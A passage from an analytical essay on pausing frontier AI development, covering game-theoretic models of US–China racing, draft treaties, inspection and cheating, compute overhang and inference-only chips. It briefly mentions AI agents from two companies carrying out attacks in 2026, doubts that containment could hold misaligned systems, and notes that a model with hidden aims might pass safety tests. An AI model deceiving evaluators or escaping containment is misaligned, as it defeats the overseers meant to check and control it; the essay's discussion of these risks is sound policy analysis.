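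Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American rush to get there first could provoke the competition it was meant to win. They want the United States to improve AI safety both alone and with others. But China might not stay restrained during an American pause, because an American lead that looks impossible to close today would look much easier to close if the United States stopped advancing.

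Some invented numbers show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a country has a 90 per cent chance of arriving first if it races and a 60 per cent chance if it goes carefully. Whoever arrives first has a 60 per cent chance of keeping control of its AI after a race and an 80 per cent chance otherwise.

| Outcome | Race | Go carefully |
|---|---|---|
| The country wins and keeps control | 54% | 48% |
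| Its rival wins and keeps control | 6% | 32% |
| Nobody has control | 40% | 20% |

Racing raises the chance of the best outcome by six percentage points but doubles the chance of the worst. If losing control is worth 0 and the country's own victory is worth 1, racing is the better choice only if a rival's victory is worth less than about 0.23. Someone who expects a rival's victory to bring permanent tyranny may value it below that, while someone who expects the rival to be richer and more powerful but still human will value it well above.

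In the table, caution lowers a country's chance of arriving first. Export controls and better security could reduce that disadvantage by letting a country go more slowly and still win, but neither would make its AI easier to control.

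## Whether rivals could stop together

If the United States and China stopped together, neither would fall behind the other. In Gan's model, a one-year joint pause spent on safety research leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29 per cent when only the leader pauses. But a joint pause can last longer, because a leader pausing alone has to restart before the follower overtakes it. If the joint pause lasts three years, the chance falls to 2.3 per cent.

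These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If the second country carries on, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe. The figures also assume that both countries keep their word, though each might do better by secretly breaking it.

### Whether racing pays if the other side stops

Gan models the temptation to race as a simple game between two countries. Each values survival at 1 and full control of what happens afterwards at 4. If only one country races, it gets all the control; otherwise they share it equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both stop, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Racing takes 0.8 off a country's payoff, and stopping takes off 0.2. For example, if both stop, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, which is 2.5. The first number in each cell of the table is the country's own payoff,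 and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country stops | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Country races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the rival stops, the country does better by racing (3.2) than by stopping (2.5). If the rival races, the country still does better by racing (1.0) than by stopping (0.6). The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 by stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop won't change either side's choice unless breaking it carries a penalty.

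Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people are too quick to assume that AI is like this. In his example, if a country builds superintelligence first, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent. The country thinks the risk would be 60 per cent if its rival did so first, because it trusts its own engineers more. If neither rushes, the risk is 10 per cent.

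Suppose each country assigns a value of 100 to a future it leads, 70 to a shared future, 40 to a future its rival leads and 0 to extinction. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country stops | 63, 63 | 16, 50 |
| Country races | 50, 16 | 33, 33 |

Racing alone is now worth 50, less than the 63 from a shared stop, so a country that expects its rival to stop should stop too, even without a treaty. If it expects its rival to race, it should race. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. With these numbers, a country should stop if it thinks there is at least a 57 per cent chance that its rival will. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since a government that announces its rival is bound to race gives the rival a reason to do so.

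However, the second table applies only if the risk is very high. With these values, a country does better by racing alone than by sharing a stop if the risk of racing alone is below 37 per cent. A government that put the risk at 10 per cent, as many experts do, would again face a prisoner's dilemma unless it cared much less about who led the world afterwards.

Carlsmith also points out that a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary fits neither table, because that leader would race whatever the rival did and would not want a joint stop. Trump's public remarks about AI sound more like those of such a leader than those of one who wants to stop but is afraid to go first.

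### How bad losing control would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it has built, which is a disaster for both states. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win.

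A safe win is worth 1. Coming second safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if the winner takes all. Losing control costs *C*. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when:

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, 0.85, and *L* is the state's chance of losing when both choose the same policy. *B* measures how much a state gains in speed by racing. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. More uncertainty makes cutting corners less likely to decide the outcome. If the rival races, the condition is harder to meet:

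C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

The table uses these formulas to show, for a few cases, how large *C* must be before a state pauses. σ is 0.1 in every row except the second.

| Situation | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, second place is worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
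| Frontrunner with a 73% chance of winning, winner takes all | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Laggard with a 27% chance of winning, winner takes all | 2.8 | 13.4 |

In the first row, both states race if they put *C* below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where a joint pause lasts if each trusts the other. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. There is also a fourth possibility, in which a frontrunner far enough ahead to be careful may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. In the winner-takes-all case, this requires the frontrunner to have about a 79 per cent chance of winning.

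The last two rows suggest that unequal rivals would find it hard to agree on a pause. The frontrunner would join if losing control were only 0.4 times as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 0.4), but the laggard would not join until *C* reached 2.8. By this reasoning, a clear American lead makes a pause easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

Roussel and colleagues say the space for a moratorium "currently appears limited", because governments still seem to care more about winning than about losing control. They think this is changing, and point to the open letters of 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence is rather weak, because Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and founding an institute is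 a very small sacrifice for a government compared with giving up superintelligence.

The model also makes a pause look like a small sacrifice, because when both states pause, one of them still goes on to build a safe superintelligence and collects the prize. That is closer to a careful race than a moratorium, and a ban that might last for decades would offer governments much less. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

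### A draft treaty that could last for decades

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, have described what a long ban would require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would try to bring in every other country.

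The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek's R1 used about four times that amount, and if today's leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, they are at a thousand times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

Governments would also have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. A small group could therefore do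 modest experiments in secret but could hardly train a frontier model.

The most controversial part is a ban on research into better ways of building general AI. Scher and colleagues say that such restrictions are normally a bad idea but that limits on chips would fail without them. The compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take fewer than 10^22 after a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. Inspectors would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

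If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, sanctions, visa bans and controls on chip exports. If these failed, its members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the country's AI project by other means. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, so that governments don't take such measures unnecessarily. But everyone would know that carrying out a threat to disrupt a nuclear power's data centres would be dangerous.

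The agreement has no end date. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and there were strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades. They reject a delay of about five years as possibly too short, partly because governments would also want time to deal with unemployment and concentrations of power.

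They acknowledge that the plan would forgo benefits from AI, end the American lead and create some risk that governments would abuse their new powers. They also say there is no political will for it yet. They would start with transparency measures and add the stricter rules in stages.

### A five-year pause at the level of top experts

The AI Futures Project wants a shorter stop that begins much later. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and better known as Plan A, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

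The two countries reach an agreement in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training models there, below a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time. In 2035, when AI systems match the best human experts, the governments stop raising it. For five years, huge numbers of these systems work on alignment under close guard, and development restarts in 2040.

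Life would still feel fast under Plan A, which is meant to prevent a loss of control. The interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor. Workers would need the generous public payments the plan includes.

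Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the writing, gives three reasons why the pause has to end: agreements between rivals tend to break down, better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on easily hidden equipment, and auditors would not find everything. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. *A short summary of AI 2040* adds that if a permanent pause collapsed, the race might resume in worse geopolitical conditions.

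The two plans tolerate very different amounts of hidden compute. In a country with the equivalent of ten million H100s, Plan A's 1.5 per cent would be 150,000, over nine thousand times the 16 that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Plan A can tolerate this much only because it is meant to finish before a hidden project gets far. MIRI's draft has no such deadline, so it has to leave cheats much less compute.

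Supporters of Plan A also disagree with Scher and colleagues about when to stop. Plan A's supporters want AI systems as good as the best human experts because these could do an enormous amount of alignment research. They rely on containment in case the systems are misaligned, though Astral Codex Ten admits that containment would not hold a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains such systems, because once they exist, governments would have to police how people run AI as well as how they train it. They also doubt that anyone could justifiably trust the systems' research. The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 are a bad sign for containment, though those agents worked in far less secure conditions than Plan A describes.

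### How long both sides would keep an agreement

In Gan's model, an agreement can last if inspections are good enough that neither country gains by cheating and if they cost no more than each country gains from cooperating.

Under the first payoff table, a country that secretly restarts gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts too, and both get 1.0. A country that cheats with a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as it would get by cooperating honestly. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would miss most of it.

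The chance of catching a cheat in time is:

1 − e^(−mw)

Here *m* is the strength of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover an existing breach. The response window, *w*, is the number of months the other country has to respond before it is too late. In the main example, the follower is the likely cheat, and the window closes when it catches up with its rival. Reaching 32 per cent requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*, so halving the response window doubles the monitoring required.

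At the start of a pause, the window is 12 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country 0.86. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so both are willing to pay for it. If they spent the whole 1.5 on monitoring, they could deter cheating with a window as short as 6.9 months.

The window, which is the time a secret project needs to catch up with the leader, shrinks even if both countries comply fully, because Gan assumes that their compute keeps growing while training is paused. A project that starts on the first day needs 12 months. One that starts a year later has more chips and needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the burden of adequate inspections outweighs the agreement's value to either side.

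The next table shows how long cooperation lasts in a planned 36-month pause. Each row changes one thing.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equally good safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
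| The leader would get 55% of the control after a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never begins |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts for almost the whole pause. By month 31.8, a side that cheats has too little time left to catch up before the planned restart.

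Close rivals have a harder time stopping together because a country that cheats has a smaller gap to close. If the two countries are equal in capability and compute, and a secret lead of 12 months would be decisive, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if a six-month lead would be decisive, cooperation never begins. Cheaper inspections matter most in these cases. If inspections cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin with a follower that has as much compute as the leader.

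Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. The dates can also change a lot with the level of danger. In the game, a race carries a 40 per cent risk, but in Gan's main scenario the risk is 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, and the follower would know this. Cooperation becomes possible only at month 6.1, once safety research has made restarting less deadly, and it ends at month 10.4. When a full-speed development programme carries a 25 per cent risk, cooperation lasts only a few days, because avoiding the race is worth less.

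Real governments might also want more than Gan's version of deterrence. A country that cheats despite the inspections still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring. Even if each country spent everything it gained from the agreement on monitoring, inspectors would catch only 49 per cent of cheats in time at the start. A president who believed that a rival's success would be catastrophic might refuse to sign on those terms, even if cheating looked irrational in theory.

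### Whether Plan A's pause could last

Plan A's pause would have to hold for 60 months, nearly twice as long as the most favourable case in the table. But Gan's example assumes that a secret project can keep gaining compute. Under Plan A, both countries would supervise chip production, so new chips would go to audited data centres and a hidden stock would hardly grow. That would remove most of the reason the window shrinks. Inspectors would also have six years of practice before the pause began, which should make monitoring cheaper.

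Plan A stops at a level that makes cheating more dangerous, though. Gan's example freezes AI once it can automate software engineering, while Plan A freezes it at about the level where Gan's takeoff ends, where the same compute produces research ten times as fast. A small hidden project could achieve much more with such models, especially if it also stole the results of the alignment work.

Neither chip controls nor secret inspections would prevent an open breach. A government could expel the auditors and take over the data centres on its own territory, which would contain nearly all of its chips. The other side would know at once, but it would need a way to respond. Carlsmith mentions one grim possibility, in which countries agree to build their data centres where rivals could easily attack them if cooperation broke down.

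### What arms control has achieved

The most encouraging precedent is the treaty Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987 to destroy all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by the middle of 1991. They inspected each other's bases at short notice and watched the missiles being destroyed. American inspectors also lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, for 13 years to check what left it, while Soviet, and later Russian, inspectors did the same in Utah. Since two governments with thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other accepted this, it is conceivable that rivals would accept inspectors in data centres.

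But a forbidden training run is harder to recognise than a missile. The same chips can serve customers or train a new model, so an inspector has to know what they are computing, which could expose trade secrets or military work. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself make a country less secure. Gan cites their argument but counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so his example leaves out this security risk. Astral Codex Ten predicts that equipment that could monitor data centres for both sides will be ready within one or two years, and says that its author has recommended grants to organisations working on it. No one will know how reliable such equipment is until someone has tested it against a government trying to fool it.

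A ban on research would be harder still to verify. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The convention had no inspections, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. MIRI's draft would include inspections, but the Soviet case is a warning against relying on whistleblowers, since so many people kept the secret for so long.

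Negotiations can also take longer than AI developers are likely to wait. Talks on the 1987 treaty began in 1981 and broke down for over a year. Scher and colleagues note that START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. If talks on AI began now and took as long, they would finish at the end of 2035. Plan A's pause is supposed to be under way by then, and the plan allows only until 2029 for talks.

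Nuclear weapons agreements have varied widely in how long they lasted. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian weapons for most of three decades, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The 1987 treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it. Five years is well within this range, but cheating would be a greater danger to an AI agreement. A country that broke a missile treaty usually needed years to build enough missiles to matter, whereas in Gan's example a cheat needs months.

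### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

In September, Beijing dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported in an article also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and malicious competition would "serve no one's interests". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted tighter controls on chips for China, which Beijing was unlikely to welcome. The response shows how poorly an offer of restraint is received when it comes with a plan to stay ahead, but Guo did not rule out a joint agreement.

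Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might want a pause more than the United States does. Its leaders have similar worries about social disruption and losing control, and because they are behind, an agreement that enforced a tie would suit them. In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, the laggard is the last to accept a pause. Which is right may depend on the terms. An agreement that froze the United States six months ahead would offer China little, but one that let both countries reach the same ceiling, as Plan A does, would remove much of China's reason to cheat. It would also require the United States to give up the lead that Trump says he wants to keep.

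After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China–US AI Dialogue. The two governments planned another exchange by November. Neither is known to have proposed a limit on AI training in these talks. The incident channel would not pause AI development, but it could help prevent a crisis if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers.

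Carlsmith is more hopeful about restraint within a country than between countries. A national government can make every company meet the same safety standard, but there is no world government to do the same for nations, and he doubts that people should want one. He still thinks countries should start "building the brakes" before anyone agrees to use them. He argues that opponents who accept that AI might kill everyone without a slowdown, but refuse to prepare for one, are in effect saying "our plan is to die".

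The two countries could do much of that preparation without trusting each other or slowing down yet. Governments could record where new chips go, pay for monitoring equipment and let engineers from both countries try to defeat it. This would also make a later agreement more likely in Gan's model, where halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation by more than a year. Chips are easiest to track before more countries have built large data centres, and MIRI's researchers warn that governments may begin to build secret ones.

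## What builds up during a pause and how it ends

Under an agreement to stop training frontier models, chip factories would keep running and researchers would keep working. When training resumed, developers would have more chips and better methods than when they stopped, so they could advance faster than before. This build-up, known as a compute overhang, could undo part of the delay.

### What keeps improving while training stops

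Companies would keep adding chips during a pause because they need them to serve customers as well as to train models. A data centre used to serve customers during the pause could switch to training the day the pause ended, so its chips are part of the overhang even if they were never idle.

Developers would also collect data. They can learn where models fail from customers' conversations and use existing models to write new training material. Somala's *Ban the H20* describes a loop in which models that reason at length produce examples good enough to train stronger models. During a pause, developers could produce these examples and store them for later. With more chips, existing models could also reason for longer, which would make them somewhat more capable without further training.

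Researchers could also keep improving algorithms, since they can test many ideas on models small enough to be allowed during a pause. Coding agents would give them plenty of help.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, warns that progress after a pause would resume in "one giant jump". Developers would go straight to a much more powerful model without first finding and fixing the faults of intermediate models. Belrose opposed a pause partly for this reason.

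### How much of a year the overhang takes back

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute. After a year's pause, a developer therefore has four times the compute, and progress restarts at twice the speed it would have had at the same level of capability without the pause.

Under the same assumptions, a 12-month pause delays the final model by only 5.2 months, because the overhang makes up the other 6.8. If research speed doubles each year, the research a developer completes by month *t* is 2^(t/12) − 1, in suitable units. (Better models speed up research too, but equally at each level of capability with or without a pause, so they don't affect the comparison.) Development takes 18 months at full speed, so it requires 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83 units. A developer that pauses for the first 12 months has completed 2^(t/12) − 2 units by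 month *t*, so it finishes in month 23.2. Without an overhang, it would finish in month 30.

The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| During the 12-month pause | Delay to the final model | Time taken back |
|---|---|---|
| Compute does not grow | 12 months | None |
| Compute doubles | 8.4 months | 3.6 months |
| Compute quadruples, as Gan assumes | 5.2 months | 6.8 months |
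| The same, but four times the compute raises research speed by only 41% | 7.6 months | 4.4 months |
| Compute quadruples and algorithms become three times as efficient | 1.3 months | 10.7 months |

The last row treats better algorithms as extra chips, which Gan does not do. Gan's six-month doubling time and square-root relationship are also uncertain assumptions. The doubling time comes from the compute used in training runs since the early 2010s, which can grow faster than the total supply of chips if developers use more chips per run.

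A later pause would delay the final model longer but make the restart more abrupt. If the developer stops for a year in month 15, halfway up the capability scale, the final model arrives 10.6 months late. But the second half, where Gan puts three quarters of the danger, then takes about six weeks instead of three months.

The overhang adds only modestly to the risk in Gan's calculations. When a developer moves its capability compute to safety for a year and then keeps to its old schedule, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. It is 20 per cent in a version where the pause starts six weeks later and the developer restarts with its full share of compute. But the model assumes that the speed of an advance doesn't affect how dangerous it is. If faster advances are more dangerous because people have less time to notice mistakes, Gan's figures understate the problem.

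A developer could instead resume development at the old speed and use the extra chips for safety. After a year's pause, an eighth of its compute would do as much capability research as half did before. In Gan's most cautious version, every chip works on safety for a year, and seven eighths of them stay on safety after development resumes. This reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, even if safety research is about 30 per cent less productive than Gan assumes. But customers would get no service for 30 months, which few AI companies could survive.

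### Whether companies would keep buying chips

The overhang would be smaller if a pause made chips a worse investment. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that the capital behind AI companies "bets on speed". Many investors would presumably spend less if they no longer expected better models. That could make a big difference, because chips improve much more slowly than total compute grows. Epoch AI found that the computing power a dollar could buy grew about 32 per cent a year from 2006 to 2021, doubling about every two and a half years. To quadruple compute in a year, companies mostly have to buy more chips.

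On the other hand, companies have already ordered many of those chips. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, many with multi-year commitments. Companies also need chips to run their existing models. Normal Computing's *AI inference needs new hardware* cites Deloitte figures showing that running models took a third of AI compute in 2023 and half in 2025, and was projected to take two thirds in 2026. If companies cancelled the third of their new chips meant for training but bought the rest, compute would triple during a year's pause instead of quadrupling, and the overhang would still undo five and a half months of the pause.

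AI Impacts asked whether other technologies had developed overhangs and answered "No". A reader objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. This objection is a good reason not to rely much on the comparison.

Chip purchases would probably change little during a six-month pause, because companies would already have signed the contracts. In a ten-year pause, the contracts would run out, and new orders would depend on how much companies could earn from existing models. Gan's constant doubling is therefore much more plausible for a short pause than for a long one.

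### Better algorithms under a compute limit

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research because better algorithms make a limit on compute less effective. Estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the compute needed every six months.

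Over a ten-year pause, training would become about 380 times as efficient if the compute it needs halved every 14 months, and 17 million times as efficient if it halved every five months. At these rates, if governments capped training at a hundredth of the compute in today's largest runs, someone could match today's best models within the cap after 2.8 to 7.8 years.

A pause might slow algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much of the improvement since 2012 came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, and that small models had improved far more slowly. If researchers could no longer do large runs, they might overlook such methods, and a small secret project would benefit less from the ones already known.

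*Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which inspectors can no longer find a forbidden training run. As algorithms improve each year, developers can train increasingly dangerous models below that size. A government could keep lowering the compute limit, but that would eventually affect universities, small companies and people with powerful home computers.

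### Chips that can run AI but not train it

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper that proposed addressing the overhang by restricting chip production. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained their "hardwired" pause to Nautilus. The United States and China would stop producing chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. The pause would last about ten years.

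Training a model requires chips to work out how each weight contributed to an error and then adjust it, while running a model leaves its weights unchanged. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that during training, every chip shares its results with all the others before the next step can begin, so the tens of thousands of chips involved need fast connections. Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training, and that manufacturers could make it run only approved models.

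Some designs go further and build a model's weights into the chip's wiring, as *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes. Taalas, a start-up, says it can deliver such chips about two months after it receives a model's weights. They are hard to sell today because a better model soon makes them obsolete. In a Mint column, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue that a pause would make the chips more attractive. But if researchers found a dangerous flaw in a model, its owner could not retrain the version in the wiring and would have to filter its answers or replace the chips.

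This plan deals with overhang better than an ordinary pause does. New chips would not increase anyone's ability to train models, and governments would phase out the old ones. Developers would restart with fewer training chips than they had when they stopped, and rebuilding their stock would take time. Better algorithms and stored data would still speed them up.

Existing chips are the most immediate problem, because governments would have to find and monitor them until replacements arrived. Fithian thinks sales and tax records would reveal most of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that governments and exporters could introduce within about a year to establish where chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald designed these checks for export controls but say they could also help monitor an international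 agreement. Fithian admits that the tools for proving that a chip is not training anything still need work.

He takes comfort from how large a secret training run would have to be. By his estimate, training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips running for four to six months, which would be very hard to hide. But the number of chips needed would fall as algorithms improved. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a team could match Astra after five years with about 550 of the same chips running for the same time. Their range runs from 24 chips to about 5,100. A cheat would gain little by matching Astra, since everyone else could still use it, but on the central estimate, 5,000 hidden chips running the improved algorithms could do the equivalent of about nine times Astra's training. The *Mint* column accepts that cheating could get easier to hide and says the length of the pause would depend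 partly on this.

Secret production of new chips would be much harder. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German company for the machines' mirrors. China can build the next-best type of machine but still needs foreign parts. Fithian concedes that it would be much harder to stop a superpower that openly refused to pause, and the ten-year plan assumes that both countries want a pause.

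If governments scrapped the old chips early, they would destroy a lot of recent investment. Letting the chips wear out would cost less but require years more monitoring. Companies would recover some of the money because specialised chips can be cheaper to run. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) explains that mainstream AI chips have far more arithmetic power than they need to generate text, and too little memory. For research that does need training, the *Mint* column suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" where scientists would declare their work and do it openly. Alignment researchers could work there too, although they might discover better algorithms.

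### Ending on a date or on a condition

A pause with a fixed end date is easy to write into law, but Astral Codex Ten reports that the organisers of the 2023 debate could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause. Most people expected AI companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway. A known end date also encourages an overhang, because it gives investors a reason to have chips ready when training resumes.

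A pause can instead last until a condition is met. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability, and resume once they have analysed it and taken adequate precautions. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which could last for decades, sets a condition that is much harder to meet. The AI Futures Project's stopgap pause would last only until governments had rules under which training could resume.

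If a pause ends on a set date, its length is known but the danger remaining at the end is uncertain. Ending it when a condition is met instead fixes the remaining danger but leaves the length uncertain. The table illustrates this with Gan's formulas for a pause in which compute moves from capability work to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research | Later hazard left after a fixed 12 months | Time needed to cut later hazard to a quarter |
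|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 11% | 7.5 months |
| Half as high | 33% | 15 months |
| A tenth as high | 80% | 6.2 years |

A pause that lasts until a safety condition is met could end sooner than one with a cautiously chosen end date, if safety research goes well. If the research goes badly, developers would have to wait for years, while a rival outside the agreement might keep going. In practice, regulators would also have to judge the hazard from tests, which a model with hidden aims might pass. They might therefore never get proof of safety if they demanded it, and could let a dangerous project restart if they accepted less.

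### Whether a temporary pause could become permanent

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that a pause might last much longer than its supporters intended. He cited the ban on nuclear tests above ground and some bans on genetic engineering as temporary measures that became permanent. He also pointed to regulators so strict that hardly anyone built a nuclear power station for decades. In March 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Germany's government ordered a three-month shutdown of the country's oldest reactors. They never restarted, and the last of the newer ones closed in 2023.

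An overhang could make this more likely, because each extra year of waiting makes the restart more frightening. Under Gan's assumptions, compute would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause, and the 18 months of development would then fit into less than one month. Real training runs and experiments could not go that fast. Still, a government told to expect anything close to that speed might well extend the pause, which would make the overhang even larger.

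Barnett thought an indefinite pause would either collapse or need increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain it. He preferred a licensing system. David Manheim, who wants an agency to monitor frontier models, came to accept that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But he did not believe a policy would stay in place indefinitely after people agreed it no longer served a purpose.

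Astral Codex Ten argues that it is silly to worry that a pause would lead to a world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail by being too weak. It says people might support a ban on frontier models, but not one that interfered with their laptops. It is less sure that a pause would end on time, and says people a century ago would have been surprised at how effectively California has banned building houses. It also argues that a permanent ban could be worse than AI, because humanity would face its other dangers without AI's help.

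These answers are persuasive about a worldwide police state, but less so about a national ban that stays in place through inertia. As algorithms improved, such a ban would probably stop preventing dangerous AI. It might fail in the worst way, with law-abiding developers still waiting while others trained in secret.

### If the pause collapses

The ban on nuclear testing that Barnett mentions began with a pause that collapsed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever built. The United States also resumed that September, and more nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. The treaty banning tests in the atmosphere followed in 1963.

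A frontier AI pause could break down in a similar way, and by then each side would have less time to respond than at the start. Belrose expected that once countries outside a pause began to catch up, there would be political pressure to lift it as soon as possible, which would make a gradual restart difficult.

Governments could agree on the terms of the restart before the pause began. They might raise a ceiling on capability in steps, or limit the share of compute that companies put into capability research. In Gan's model, capping that share at an eighth would restore the original pace after a one-year pause, and capping it at about 3 per cent would do so after a two-year pause. But these limits work only if governments still enforce them when training resumes. If one side left the agreement, the other would have little reason to keep most of its chips on safety research. The hardwired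 plan would offer some protection in its later years, because a country that left would have few chips it could train on.

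## Who gains and loses power when development slows

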